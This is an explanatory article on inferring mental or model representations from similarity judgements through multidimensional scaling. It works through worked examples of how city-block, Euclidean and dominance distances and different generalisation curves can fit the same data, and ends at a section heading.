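# Can similarity judgements determine what a model represents?

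## How do researchers infer a representation from similarity judgements?

A similarity judgement is a response that shows how similarly a person, an animal or a machine treats two things. Psychologists have used such judgements since the middle of the twentieth century to study mental representation, the internal description of objects that someone uses to recognise, compare or sort them. Researchers cannot observe that description directly, so they collect a table of similarities, search for a set of points whose distances reproduce the table, and read the arrangement of the points as a picture of the representation. Researchers now use the same procedure to study AI models.

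Two researchers can infer different representations from the same table of similarity judgements. Suppose a volunteer compares four rectangles: a small square, a copy twice as wide, a copy twice as tall, and a copy doubled both ways. She judges two rectangles more alike when they share a width or a height than when they share neither. The first researcher maps the four rectangles to the corners of a square, with width running across and height running up, and reports that she represents width and height. The second researcher rotates this map by 45 degrees, so that the small and large squares lie at opposite ends of one axis and the wide and tall rectangles lie at opposite ends of the other. He reports that she represents area and shape. Rotation doesn't change the straight-line distances between the points, so both maps fit the table equally well, even though the researchers disagree about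 what she represents.

### What goes into the table

In the simplest task, people rate how similar two things are. In 1954 the psychologist Gösta Ekman had 31 people rate every pair among 14 colours, on a scale from no similarity to identical. Groenen and van de Velden (2004), in *Multidimensional Scaling*, reprint the average ratings, rescaled so that 0 means identical and 1 means completely different. Violet (434 nanometres) and the next colour (445 nanometres) score 0.14, while violet and a yellowish green (555 nanometres) score 0.96. Violet and deep red score only 0.84, although they are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum.

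Other researchers measure how often people confuse two stimuli, and take more frequent confusion to mean greater similarity. *The Past, Present, and Future of Multidimensional Scaling* (Groenen and Borg, 2013) describes a 1957 experiment in which 598 people who did not know Morse code heard pairs of signals and said whether the two were the same. Listeners confused the signals for B and D 62 per cent of the time in one order and 31 per cent in the other. Distance is the same in both directions, so an analyst who wants to map the signals averages the two rates and treats the difference between them as error.

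To collect generalisation data, an experimenter can train a pigeon to respond to one colour, then show it other colours and record how often it responds to each. In an odd-one-out task, people see three items and pick the one that does not belong, which marks the remaining pair as the most alike. Researchers combine these choices over many triples into a table of similarities.

The tasks do not all measure the same thing. In *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world* (1994), the American psychologist Roger Shepard argued that generalisation is a decision that two things are of the same kind. People make this decision even about things they can easily tell apart, such as a red apple and a green one. Confusing two Morse signals, by contrast, is a failure to tell them apart. Treating both generalisation and confusion as measures of one underlying distance is therefore an assumption.

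### Points, a distance function and a curve

The inference rests on a chain of three assumptions. Each item corresponds to a point, whose coordinates are its values on some internal dimensions. A distance function turns the coordinates of two points into one number. A generalisation curve then turns that number into behaviour: the greater the distance, the lower the rating or the rarer the confusion. In symbols,

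similarity of i and j = g(d(xᵢ, xⱼ)),

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the two points, d is the distance function and g is the curve. Groenen and Borg spell out the psychological reading. A person who compares two objects notes how far they differ on each dimension and combines those differences into an overall impression. The experimenter sees only the left side of the equation. Everything on the right is an assumption or an estimate, and a change in one part can make up for a change in another.

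Most work draws the distance function from one family, named after the mathematician Hermann Minkowski:

d(x, y) = (|x₁ − y₁|^r + |x₂ − y₂|^r + …)^(1/r).

The exponent r sets how much large differences outweigh small ones. If two items differ by 3 on one dimension and by 4 on another, the distance with r = 1 is the sum of the differences, 7. With r = 2, the formula is Pythagoras's theorem and gives √(9 + 16) = 5. As r grows without limit, the distance approaches the larger difference, 4. The table compares this pair with one that differs by 6 on a single dimension.

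| Distance function | Exponent r | Pair differing by 3 and 4 | Pair differing by 0 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City-block | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Euclidean | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Dominance | infinity | 4 | 6 |

The first pair is less similar than the second under city-block distance, but more similar under the other two distance functions. If a researcher knew the coordinates, a single judgement of which pair is more similar would rule out either city-block distance or the other two. But the researcher has to infer the coordinates from the same judgements, and the fitting procedure can adjust them to fit whichever distance function the researcher has chosen.

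For the curve, the best-known proposal is a law that Shepard (1987), in *Toward a universal law of generalization for psychological science*, put forward for all kinds of stimuli. The probability that a response learned to one item will carry over to another falls off roughly exponentially with the distance between them in psychological space:

g(d) = exp(−d/k),

where k is a constant that sets how fast the curve falls. With k = 5, the pair that differs by 3 and 4 generalises with probability 0.25 under city-block distance, 0.37 under Euclidean and 0.45 under dominance. With k = 7, city-block distance also gives 0.37. One pair on its own, then, cannot separate the distance function from the steepness of the curve.

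Shepard supported the law with colour data from people and from pigeons, among other sets, and a one-parameter exponential fitted both closely. He also derived the law. Suppose an animal eats an unfamiliar berry and comes to no harm. Harmless berries occupy some region of its psychological space, and the animal knows only that the region contains this berry. It needs to estimate the probability that the region also contains a second berry at distance d. On a single dimension, a region of length s that contains the first berry also contains the second with probability 1 − d/s, or zero if d exceeds s. The animal has to average this probability over the lengths it considers possible. If those are 2, 4 and 10, equally likely, the average is 0.72 at distance 1, 0.32 at distance 3 and 0.17 at distance 5, so it falls steeply and then flattens out. Shepard showed that almost any reasonable distribution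 of lengths gives something close to an exponential, and that the distribution that assumes least about length gives an exponential exactly.

*The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) extends the law well beyond simple laboratory stimuli, using 605,019 human similarity and generalisation judgements of natural images. However, the evidence depends on a fitted map, because that is where researchers get the distances they plot generalisation against. In Shepard's two colour examples, the map was Euclidean. He argued that the data, not the fitting method, determine the shape of the curve. This is a reasonable defence of the exponential, but it does not show that Euclidean distance was the right choice.

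### Building a map from rank order

Researchers produce these maps with multidimensional scaling. In its early form, which the psychometrician Warren Torgerson made workable in 1952, the analyst first converted similarities into tentative distances with a formula fixed in advance, then solved for the coordinates. The formula was the weak point, because a rating of 8 need not mean twice as much similarity as a rating of 4. Meulman recounts in *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling* that Shepard, at Bell Laboratories in the early 1960s, merged the two stages and replaced the formula with the single requirement that less similar pairs lie farther apart. His colleague Joseph Kruskal then turned the idea into a statistical fitting problem. In *Multidimensional Scaling by Optimizing Goodness of Fit to a Nonmetric Hypothesis* (1964), he defined a measure of how badly a configuration violates that requirement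 and looked for the configuration that violates it least.

In an example with three items, people judge A and B most alike, A and C next, and B and C least alike. The analyst chooses a distance function and a number of dimensions, here one, and the program starts from an arbitrary configuration, with A at 0, B at 2 and C at 5. From the most similar pair to the least, the distances are 2, 5 and 3. They should increase in that order, but the third is smaller than the second. The program then finds the numbers closest to these distances that never decrease in that order. These numbers, which statisticians call disparities, are 2, 4 and 4.

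Stress measures the gap between distances and disparities. In Kruskal's usual version, one adds up the squared gaps (0 + 1 + 1 = 2), divides by the sum of the squared distances (4 + 25 + 9 = 38), and takes the square root to get 0.23. The program moves the points slightly to lower stress, recomputes the distances and disparities, and repeats until stress stops falling.

Placing C at −3 fits the three items perfectly, with distances of 2, 3 and 5 and zero stress. But a program that moves the items in small steps may never reach this arrangement, because C would have to pass B, where stress rises to 0.58. Groenen and Borg report that this problem is frequent, especially in maps with few dimensions. Analysts commonly guard against it by running the program from many starting configurations.

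Rank order alone can yield distances if there are enough items. With three items it barely constrains them, because any triangle whose sides are in the right order fits, but the number of constraints grows quickly as items are added. Ekman's 14 colours form 91 pairs, which allow up to 4,095 comparisons of one pair with another, while a flat map has only 28 coordinates to adjust. The resulting map is close to a circle, although nothing in the program specifies one. Wavelength runs along a line, but people find violet and red more alike than violet and green, so the line has to bend until its ends approach each other.

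The analyst still has to choose the number of dimensions. Adding a dimension never worsens the best attainable fit, so analysts usually plot stress against the number of dimensions and stop where the curve bends. Groenen and van de Velden think that how easily the map can be interpreted is perhaps a more important criterion. Analysts sometimes accept a worse fit to make a map easier to interpret. For the Morse signals, Groenen and Borg compare an unconstrained map, which has a stress of 0.18, with one constrained to group the signals into bands by their length and their mix of short and long beeps. The constrained map has a stress of 0.21, but they find it much easier to interpret.

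Stress measures the misfit between a map and a table, given a distance function the analyst chose beforehand. A low value does not show that the distance function was correct, because a different function may fit the table equally well with different coordinates.

### What hangs on the distance function

*The psychophysical dimensions of similarity among random shapes* describes Euclidean distance as the usual choice and names one notable exception, the city-block model that the psychologist Fred Attneave proposed in 1950. In a passage that Frank (2006) quotes in *Feature network models for proximity data*, Attneave wrote that the Euclidean hypothesis "assumes one frame of reference to be as good as any other", while the additive (city-block) one implies "a unique set of psychological axes".

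The four rectangles show why. On a map with width and height as its axes, the small square is at (0, 0), the wide rectangle at (1, 0), the tall one at (0, 1) and the large square at (1, 1). Under Euclidean distance, neighbouring corners are 1 apart and opposite corners 1.41, and rotating the map doesn't change this. Under city-block distance, neighbouring corners are 1 apart and opposite corners 2, but if the map is rotated so that its axes become area and shape, all six distances become 1.41. The rotated map then implies that every pair is equally alike, which contradicts the volunteer's judgements. The table therefore supports width and height over area and shape if we assume city-block distance throughout, but supports neither description over the other if we assume Euclidean distance.

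The distance function also determines when one item lies between two others. A path from (0, 0) to (3, 4) through (3, 0) has legs of length 3 and 4, for a total of 7. The city-block distance between the endpoints is also 7, so (3, 0) lies between them. Under Euclidean distance, only points on the straight line segment joining the endpoints lie between them, and the path through (3, 0) is longer than the direct distance of 5.

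Psychologists link the choice of distance function to whether the dimensions are separable or integral. People can attend to separable dimensions, such as a figure's size and orientation, one at a time. They perceive integral dimensions, such as a colour's brightness and saturation, as a whole, and separating them takes effort. Studies usually find that city-block distance suits separable dimensions and Euclidean distance suits integral ones. In two experiments that Shepard published in 1964, for example, city-block distance fit people's judgements of figures that differed in size and orientation better than Euclidean distance did.

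Shepard later proposed an explanation for the pattern, using the same argument that gave him the exponential curve. Natural kinds occupy regions of psychological space. If kinds that spread widely along one dimension also tend to spread widely along another, the points to which an animal should generalise equally form rough circles or ellipses around the known item, as under Euclidean distance. If the two spreads are unrelated, the points form diamonds, as under city-block distance. This explains why both rules might exist, but researchers can't use it to predict which rule governs a new set of items. They need experiments designed to find out.

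A study of real rectangles shows how much the conclusions depend on assumptions. Ingwer Borg and Detlev Leutner had 21 people rate all 120 pairs among 16 rectangles, with four widths and four heights, on a ten-point scale. Frank gives a two-dimensional city-block map of the averaged ratings. One axis corresponds roughly to width and the other to height, and the steps shrink as the rectangles grow. The grid is also bent, with steps in width tending to be larger for taller rectangles. The axes' closeness to width and height is informative because an analyst cannot rotate them freely under city-block distance. But it is informative only if people do combine differences by the city-block rule, which the analysis assumed.

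### Which differences between maps matter

Some differences between two maps carry no information about the mind they describe. Shifting every point by the same amount or swapping left and right leaves all distances unchanged. Enlarging the whole map multiplies every distance by the same factor, which preserves their rank order, and under the exponential law a larger k compensates for it exactly. Stretching only one axis does carry information, because it makes width, for example, count for more than height.

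Rotating a Euclidean map doesn't change the distances between its points. Many programs rotate the finished map so that the points spread out as much as possible along the first axis. An analyst who names that axis and reports it as a psychological dimension is interpreting a convention of the software. Louis Guttman, who developed a rival form of scaling in the 1960s, treated the axes only as an aid to constructing the map and looked for clusters, circles and regions, which remain under any rotation. Kruskal and most users at the time first asked what the dimensions meant. Guttman's approach was better justified under Euclidean distance, because distances can support claims about which items are neighbours or whether colours form a ring, but claims about the axes need further evidence.

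Other differences between maps change what the system is said to represent. Two maps may differ in the number of dimensions, in which items are close neighbours, or, under city-block distance, in which attributes the system represents separately. The researchers with the four rectangles disagree about the last of these. They cannot settle it from the table if both accept Euclidean distance. If both accept city-block distance, area and shape do not fit the table, although the second researcher could still make them fit by changing the distance function together with the axes.

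## How can city-block and Euclidean distance fit the same data?

A researcher who changes the distance function can often fit the data equally well by also changing the generalisation curve, the number of dimensions or the direction of the axes. Sometimes the changes cancel exactly, and then no further judgements of the same kind can distinguish the two accounts.

### Four items

Four items form a 2 by 2 grid if they combine two levels of one attribute with two levels of another, as the rectangles do. If each step along the grid has length 1, four of the six pairs of items form the sides of a square and the other two form its diagonals.

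One researcher assumes city-block distance and the exponential curve exp(−d), so the diagonals are 2 long. Another assumes Euclidean distance and the Gaussian curve exp(−d²), so the diagonals are √2 long. The Gaussian curve is nearly flat at first and later falls faster than the exponential.

| Pair | City-block distance | exp(−d) | Euclidean distance | exp(−d²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 1 | 0.368 | 1 | 0.368 |
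| Diagonal | 2 | 0.135 | 1.41 | 0.135 |

The two researchers assume different distances between opposite corners and different rates at which similarity falls with distance. These differences cancel, so both researchers predict the same table.

City-block distance with an exponential curve and Euclidean distance with a Gaussian curve can fit the same data because both multiply the similarities on each attribute. In the city-block model, this follows from exp(−(a + b)) = exp(−a) × exp(−b). *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* notes that Medin and Schaffer used a multiplicative rule of this form in their 1978 theory of how people sort things into categories. The Euclidean model also multiplies because the Gaussian curve uses squared distance, which is a sum over attributes. When each attribute has only two levels, a match contributes a factor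 of 1 and a difference contributes 0.368. Both models therefore give a diagonal pair, which differs on both attributes, a similarity of 0.368 × 0.368, or 0.135.

The same argument applies to every Minkowski exponent. With r = 3, a diagonal has length 1.26, whose cube is 2, so the curve exp(−d³) gives 0.135 again. An experiment with two levels per attribute can't distinguish these exponents if the researcher can choose the matching curve for each.

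Nosofsky (1988), in *On Exemplar-Based Exemplar Representations*, describes analyses of his own identification and categorisation data in which similarity followed a Gaussian curve instead of Shepard's exponential. His stimuli were easy to confuse, and Shepard suspected that the curve reflected noise in perception and memory. Ennis built a model of this idea, in which each item evokes a slightly different internal point every time someone sees it, and the similarity between any two points falls exponentially with distance. When the items are highly confusable, the noise makes the overall curve look Gaussian. Nosofsky found the model promising but noted that nobody had yet tested how accurately it fits.

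Chater and Vitányi, in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, report that many identification data sets look Gaussian, and they consider a similar explanation plausible. If they are right, the appropriate curve depends on how easily people can tell the items apart. The Gaussian is a serious candidate, at least for a table of confusions.

### Nine items

With a third level on each attribute, the two distances no longer predict the same similarities, at least in a flat map. The nine items sit on a 3 by 3 grid with coordinates 0, 1 and 2. Two steps along one attribute give a city-block distance of 2, the same as one step on each, so the predicted similarity is exp(−2) = 0.135. The squared Euclidean distance for those two steps is 4, so the Gaussian gives exp(−4) = 0.018.

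| Steps on the two attributes | City-block, exponential | Euclidean, Gaussian, flat grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| 2 and 0 | 0.135 | 0.018 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.050 | 0.007 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |

If the first researcher's model generated the data, the second researcher can no longer fit them with a Gaussian and an evenly spaced flat grid, but he can fit them exactly by adding dimensions. For the three levels of one attribute, he needs neighbouring levels to be 1 apart and the outer levels to be √2 apart. Those distances form a right-angled triangle, so the three levels cannot lie on a line.

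Each attribute's levels are written as two-bit codes, with 00 for level 0, 10 for level 1 and 11 for level 2. Each digit is a coordinate on its own dimension. Neighbouring levels differ in one digit and the outer levels differ in two, so the squared Euclidean distance between two levels equals the number of steps between them. The second attribute is coded in the same way, and joining the two codes gives each item four coordinates. For example, the item at level 2 on the first attribute and level 1 on the second is 1110, and the item at level 0 on both is 0000. They differ in three digits, so their squared Euclidean distance is 3, which is also the city-block distance between them. The Gaussian of the Euclidean distance and the exponential of the city-block distance therefore both give 0.050. The two functions also match for every other pair of items, 36 pairs in all.

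The researcher who uses Euclidean distance needs at least four dimensions. Each attribute needs two for its triangle, and the two triangles have to lie at right angles because the squared distances add. For rectangles of three widths and three heights, the first dimension shows whether a rectangle is wider than the narrowest, and the second shows whether it has the greatest width. The other two do the same for height. He therefore reports four yes-or-no attributes, while the researcher who uses city-block distance reports two graded ones.

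### The square root of a city-block distance

The code works for any finite set of items, whatever their coordinates and however many dimensions they have. The square root of a city-block distance is always a Euclidean distance: if D is the city-block distance between two items, some Euclidean space contains points for all the items whose distances are √D. Chu, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Functions that preserve Manhattan distances*, trace a more general theorem that includes this result to a 1938 paper by the mathematician Isaac Schoenberg. (Manhattan distance is another name for city-block distance.)

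Uneven steps need only a small change to the code. Suppose three items have the values 0, 1 and 3 on some dimension, which leaves gaps of 1 and 2 between neighbours. Each gap gets its own coordinate, which is zero for items below the gap and the square root of the gap for items above it. The three items become (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, √2). The squared distance between the outer two is 1 + 2 = 3, which equals their difference on the original dimension. In general, the squared distance between two items is the sum of the gaps between them. When every dimension is coded this way, the squared Euclidean distance between two items is the sum of their absolute differences on the original dimensions, which is the city-block distance.

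The code works because any city-block distance is a weighted sum of cuts, as Matoušek (2013) proves in *Lecture notes on metric embeddings*. A cut divides the items into two groups and counts 1 for a pair it separates and 0 for any other pair. City-block distance adds up differences and Euclidean distance adds up squared differences, but 0 and 1 are their own squares, so the two sums are the same for cuts.

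The exact match requires more dimensions. An attribute with m levels needs m − 1 coordinates, so a perfect 4 by 4 city-block grid, the layout of Borg and Leutner's 16 rectangles, would take six Euclidean dimensions. But n points never need more than n − 1 Euclidean dimensions.

The Gaussian is one of many curves that allow an exact Euclidean match. Suppose the second researcher sets his squared distance equal to f(D) for some function f. Chu and colleagues prove that this works for every set of items if and only if f is a Bernstein function, which starts at zero and has a non-negative first derivative, a non-positive second derivative, and so on with alternating signs. This means that f never decreases and its slope never increases. The straight line f(D) = D, which corresponds to the Gaussian, barely qualifies. The function f(D) = √D, which corresponds to the curve exp(−d⁴), also qualifies.

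With exp(−d⁴), the diagonals of the 2 by 2 grid have to shrink to 1.19 while the sides stay at 1, so the four items need a third dimension. The nine items of the larger grid need eight dimensions, the most that nine points can span. Another Bernstein function, 1 − exp(−D), in effect gives the bounded distance that *Similarity, Kernels, and the Triangle Inequality* (Jäkel, Schölkopf and Wichmann, 2008) derives from Shepard's law.

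### What happens if the curve must be exponential

Now suppose that both researchers accept the exponential exp(−d). Similarities of 0.368 and 0.135 then require sides of 1 and diagonals of 2. City-block distance allows this, but Euclidean distance doesn't in any number of dimensions. Call the corners A, B, C and D in order around the square. A and C are 2 apart and B is 1 from each, so in Euclidean space B must be the midpoint between A and C. The same is true of D, so B and D would coincide, although they should be 2 apart.

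Matoušek proves that for any four points in a Euclidean space, the squared diagonals add up to no more than the squared sides. Here the squared diagonals would add up to 4 + 4 = 8 and the squared sides to only 4. The rule holds for points on a line at a, b, c and d because the squared sides minus the squared diagonals equal (a − b + c − d)², which cannot be negative. In more dimensions, the same is true for each coordinate, and adding up the coordinates gives the full rule.

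The rule also shows how large the misfit must be. If the sides have length 1, at least one diagonal is at most √2 long, so the similarity of the two items it connects is at least 0.243, compared with 0.135 in the data. An experiment with a moderate number of trials could detect that difference.

Excluding Euclidean distance in this way requires a curve that falls towards zero. An exponential that starts at 1 and levels off near −3.1 passes through 0.368 at distance 1 and 0.135 at distance 1.41, so it fits the Euclidean square. That curve would make no sense for a probability of generalising, which can't be negative. But the zero of a rating scale is wherever the experimenter put the end of the scale, and if the analyst lets the program estimate where the curve levels off, Euclidean distance can't be excluded this way.

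Fixing the curve is also less effective when the true model is Euclidean. Suppose that model has an exponential curve, so that the sides of the square give 0.368 and the diagonals 0.243. A researcher who assumes city-block distance can turn the square by 22.5 degrees and resize it so that each side runs 0.71 along one axis and 0.29 along the other, for a city-block length of 1. Each diagonal then runs 1 along one axis and 0.41 along the other, for a length of 1.41. She fits the data exactly with the same curve and the same number of dimensions, but her axes correspond to neither width and height nor area and shape.

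With enough dimensions, city-block distance can reproduce any set of Euclidean distances. Matoušek's proof uses the separation between two points along each of many directions. The average of these separations over all directions is the same fraction of the straight-line distance however the pair is oriented, about 0.64 in a plane. Each direction can therefore serve as one city-block dimension. So a good fit with city-block distance and an exponential curve is weak evidence against Euclidean distance unless the researcher also limits the number of dimensions. Even a limit of two dimensions is not enough when there are only four items, as the turned square shows.

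### Adding two differences or taking the larger

In two dimensions, city-block distance has an exact counterpart that needs no new curve and no extra dimensions. For any two numbers x and y,

|x| + |y| = the larger of |x + y| and |x − y|.

If x and y have the same sign, |x + y| is the sum of their sizes and |x − y| is no larger. If they have opposite signs, |x − y| is the sum of their sizes and |x + y| is no larger. The larger of the two is always the city-block distance, so city-block distance on x and y is the same as dominance distance on x + y and x − y. For example, the pair that differs by 3 and 4 differs by 7 on the sum and by 1 on the difference, and the larger of these, 7, is also the city-block distance.

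The points at city-block distance 1 from a given point form a diamond, and the points at dominance distance 1 form a square. A diamond is a square turned by 45 degrees. Psychologists have long known about such distance-preserving correspondences. *Was Euclid an Unnecessarily Sophisticated Psychologist?* (Arabie, 1991) lists them among the topics of a survey of city-block scaling.

For rectangles, let x be the logarithm of width and y the logarithm of height. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so x + y is the logarithm of area and x − y is the logarithm of the aspect ratio, width divided by height. In base 2, a 1 by 1 square and a rectangle 8 wide and 2 high differ by 3 in log width and 1 in log height, so the city-block distance between them is 4. Their areas are 1 and 16 and their aspect ratios are 1 and 4, so they differ by 4 in log area and 2 in log aspect ratio. The larger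 of these two differences is also 4.

The first researcher can say that the volunteer notes how much two rectangles differ in width and in height and adds the differences. The second can say that she compares area and shape and responds only to whichever differs more. These claims disagree about which attributes she represents and how she combines them, but they imply the same distance for every pair of rectangles. They therefore fit any table of similarities equally well, whatever curve relates similarity to distance and however many rectangles are compared, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

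The second researcher reports area and shape because psychological width and height are logarithms of physical width and height. If they were proportional to physical width and height instead, the same algebra would give him half the perimeter and the difference between the sides.

This exact match in the same number of dimensions does not extend beyond the plane. With three attributes, the city-block distance |x| + |y| + |z| is the largest of four quantities, |x + y + z|, |x + y − z|, |x − y + z| and |x − y − z|, so the dominance account needs four dimensions. In three dimensions, the points at city-block distance 1 form an octahedron and those at dominance distance 1 form a cube, and no rotation or stretching turns one into the other.

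With no limit on the number of dimensions, dominance distance can fit any table of distances in which the direct distance between two items is never longer than the route through a third. Matoušek gives the construction, which is due to Maurice Fréchet. Each item gets one coordinate for every item in the set, equal to its distance from that item. In the 2 by 2 grid with city-block distances, the small square becomes (0, 1, 1, 2) and the large one (2, 1, 1, 0). The largest difference between their coordinates is 2, which matches their city-block distance. A finding that dominance distance fits therefore means little unless the researcher also reports how many dimensions she used.

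### Exponents that come in pairs

City-block distance has an exponent of 1, and dominance distance has an exponent of infinity. Between these extremes, an exponent of r is nearly equivalent to an exponent of r/(r − 1) once the plane is rotated by 45 degrees. For example, 1.5 corresponds to 3. Euclidean distance, with an exponent of 2, corresponds to itself because rotation leaves it unchanged.

We can compare r = 1.5 with r = 3 by computing the r = 1.5 distance from the original differences x and y, and the r = 3 distance from x + y and x − y. Multiplying the r = 3 distance by 0.794 puts both on the same scale.

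| Differences on x and y | r = 1.5 on x and y | r = 3 on x + y and x − y, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 6 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 4 and 4 | 6.35 | 6.35 |
| 3 and 4 | 5.58 | 5.56 |
| 1 and 4 | 4.33 | 4.24 |

The two agree exactly when the items differ on only one dimension and when they differ equally on both. In between, they differ by at most about 2.2 per cent. At a distance of 1 with an exponential curve, that is the difference between similarities of 0.368 and 0.360. An experimenter who measures similarity as a proportion of responses would need about 3,600 trials on a single pair just to reduce the standard error to that difference.

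An analyst who tries a series of exponents on a two-dimensional map, letting the program place the points freely each time, should therefore expect about as good a fit at 3 as at 1.5. She would describe the person in opposite ways depending on which she chose, because 1.5 lies between the city-block and Euclidean rules and 3 lies between the Euclidean and dominance rules. Unless she has independent grounds for the direction of the axes, she can at best narrow the exponent down to such a pair.

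### What rank order leaves open

A claim about the distance function therefore depends on the curve and on the number of dimensions. For the nine items, with similarities that follow the city-block model exactly, these combinations are possible:

| Distance function | Curve | Dimensions needed for an exact fit |
|---|---|---|
| City-block | exp(−d) | 2 |
| Dominance | exp(−d) | 2 |
| Euclidean | exp(−d²) | 4 |
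| Euclidean | exp(−d⁴) | 8 |
| Euclidean | exp(−d) | no number is enough |

Scaling from rank order uses only the order of the dissimilarities and doesn't assume a particular curve relating them to distance. Taking the square root of every city-block distance keeps the order the same, and a Euclidean map with enough dimensions can reproduce those square roots exactly. Any ranking that comes from a city-block map therefore also fits such a Euclidean map with zero stress.

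Euclidean distance in n − 1 dimensions can fit any ranking of the similarities among n items. The analyst can start with all the items equally far apart and then adjust the distances very slightly to put them in the required order. A perfect fit in that many dimensions carries no information about the distance function, so the number of dimensions has to be low for a fit to be informative.

Even in two dimensions, a Euclidean map can preserve the order of city-block distances. On the 3 by 3 grid, the city-block distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4. In a flat Euclidean grid, the pairs at city-block distance 1 are 1 apart, those at 2 are either 1.41 or 2 apart, those at 3 are 2.24 apart and those at 4 are 2.83 apart, so no pair is out of order. The only discrepancy is that two steps along one attribute are equal to one step on each in city-block distance, but longer in Euclidean distance. The stress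 of this grid is zero if the program may break ties in the data, and 0.10 if it has to keep tied pairs equal. In practice, noise breaks most ties in averaged ratings, and an analyst would need precise data to show that two kinds of pair are equally similar.

On a 4 by 4 grid, an evenly spaced Euclidean map puts some pairs in the wrong order. Points three steps apart on one attribute are 3 units apart on the map, and points two steps apart on both attributes are 2.83 units apart, but the city-block distances are 3 and 4. The analyst can fix this by making the middle step of each attribute 1.41 times as long as the outer ones. Both kinds of pair are then 3.41 units apart, a tie that counts as being in order, and every other pair is in order too. If someone judged a perfect 4 by 4 set of rectangles by the city-block rule, their ranking would therefore also fit a flat Euclidean map with zero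 stress. The Euclidean analyst would conclude only that the middle step in width and height looks larger than the others.

With five levels per attribute, no spacing achieves this as long as the rows and columns of the map stay straight. The distance between two items that differ by three steps on one attribute must be no longer than the distance between two that differ by two steps on both. On at least one attribute, this forces every step to be less than half the combined length of the shortest pair of consecutive steps, which is impossible. Researchers who plan to compare the two distance functions from rank order in a plane therefore have good reason to use at least five levels of each attribute, even though going from four levels to five raises the number of pairs to judge from 120 to 300.

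## Is the representation unique once the distance function is fixed?

If the two researchers agree to use Euclidean distance and collect judgements of enough items, the rank order of the judgements alone determines their map, except for its size, position, orientation and reflection. Of these, orientation matters most, because it determines which attributes the axes correspond to. City-block distance normally fixes the orientation too, but for some sets of items, two different city-block maps have the same distances.

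### How rank order fixes a Euclidean map

A ranking of similarities is a list of inequalities between distances. Suppose items A, B, C and D lie on a line in that order, and people judge A and B most alike, followed by the pairs BC, AC, CD, BD and AD. This ranking requires only that BC is longer than AB and that CD is longer than AC. The positions 0, 1, 3 and 7 meet both requirements, and so do 0, 1, 2.1 and 50. The ranking therefore allows D to be close to the others or very far away.

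Adding a fifth item, E, between C and D removes most of this freedom. If people judge C and E more alike than A and C, and D and E more alike than B and C, then the distance CD must be less than AC + BC. With A at 0, B at 1 and C at 3, D must now lie between 6 and 8.

Shepard tested the idea on artificial data before anyone had a proof. *The Analysis of Proximities* (Shepard, 1962) describes how he took points whose positions he knew, distorted the distances between them with functions that kept their order, and gave the program the results. He wanted to show that it would recover the original configuration whichever distortion he chose. Meulman quotes his recollection that the program first settled on a configuration on 17 March 1961 and that "results of surprising precision" followed regularly.

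In *Monte Carlo Simulation Studies*, Spence calls these tests small demonstrations. Around 1970, Spence and others ran much larger simulations, varying the number of points, the number of dimensions and the amount of random error. Recovery was best with many points, few dimensions and little error. Spence concludes that an analyst needs at least about six items per expected dimension, or 12 for a two-dimensional map. With fewer items, a map can have low stress yet bear almost no resemblance to the true configuration. The four rectangles fall well short of this minimum.

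Forrest Young (1970), in *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling: Recovery of Metric Information*, found that random error does not prevent recovery if the judgements sufficiently outnumber the coordinates, and that adding items raises stress while making the map more accurate. Borg (2020), in *Data Fit (Stress) vs. Model Fit (Recovery) in Multidimensional Scaling*, ran two-dimensional simulations with up to 100 points and found the same pattern when there were more than 10. With more items, the program has more noisy inequalities to satisfy, but it can also smooth out the noise. Dropping items to lower the stress may therefore make the map worse. Spence suggests comparing the stress with the value that random rankings of the same number of items would give. If it is only a third or a half of that value, the analyst can be much more confident in the map.

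### What the uniqueness theorems require

*Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal Unfolding and External Unfolding* (Arias-Castro, Berenfeld and Kane, 2023) reconstructs Shepard's 1966 argument for why recovery works. Shepard imagined infinitely many items that fill the whole space, and two maps that agree on every comparison. Items equally far from a given item on one map must then be equally far from it on the other, so converting one map to the other turns every sphere into a sphere.

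Geometers already knew that only two kinds of transformation do this. Similarity transformations combine rotation, reflection, shifting and uniform rescaling. The others involve an inversion, which moves points near the centre of a sphere far away and distant points close to the centre. An inversion changes the order of distances, so Shepard ruled it out, leaving only similarity transformations. Arias-Castro and colleagues point out that he took for granted that the second map also fills the whole space.

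Real experiments have a finite number of items. Kleindessner and Luxburg (2014), in *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding*, proved a conjecture held since the 1960s that a large finite set of points can be reconstructed approximately, up to a similarity transformation, from the order of all the distances. Arias-Castro (2015), in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, sets out the conditions. The items are points in a Euclidean space of known dimension and lie in a bounded, connected, open region, such as a finite union of balls. As their number grows, they leave no part of the region empty. The analyst knows, for any two pairs of items, which pair is farther apart.

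Arias-Castro showed that comparisons that share an item, such as whether A is closer to B or to C, are enough. This helps experimenters, who often ask that question. He also showed that, when all comparisons are available, the error in the map shrinks at least in proportion to the largest gap the items leave in the region. Arias-Castro and colleagues later proved that, in the limiting case of infinitely many items, items need to fill only some small solid region, and any others can lie anywhere.

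For the representation to be unique, the items have to fill a region with as many dimensions as the map. Suppose they lie along a straight line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the analyst fits a two-dimensional map. Bending the line into an arc of a circle changes the distances but keeps their order, as long as the arc is shorter than half the circle. On a circle of radius 1, the distances 1, 2 and 3 become 0.96, 1.68 and 1.99. The line and the arc both have zero stress, however many items along the line people judge, so an analyst who reads the curve as a second psychological dimension could be wrong.

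The surface of a sphere doesn't fill a solid region either, and *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (2026) treats that case separately. Once the sphere's centre and radius are fixed, the map can't be shifted or rescaled, so an analyst can at best recover the points up to rotation and reflection.

These theorems assume that the items are points in a Euclidean space and that the comparisons contain no errors. They do not help an analyst check the first assumption. A perfect fit to a Euclidean map does not confirm it either, because a ranking that people produced by the city-block rule can also fit such a map perfectly, as the 4 by 4 grid showed.

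### Why Euclidean axes need a further assumption

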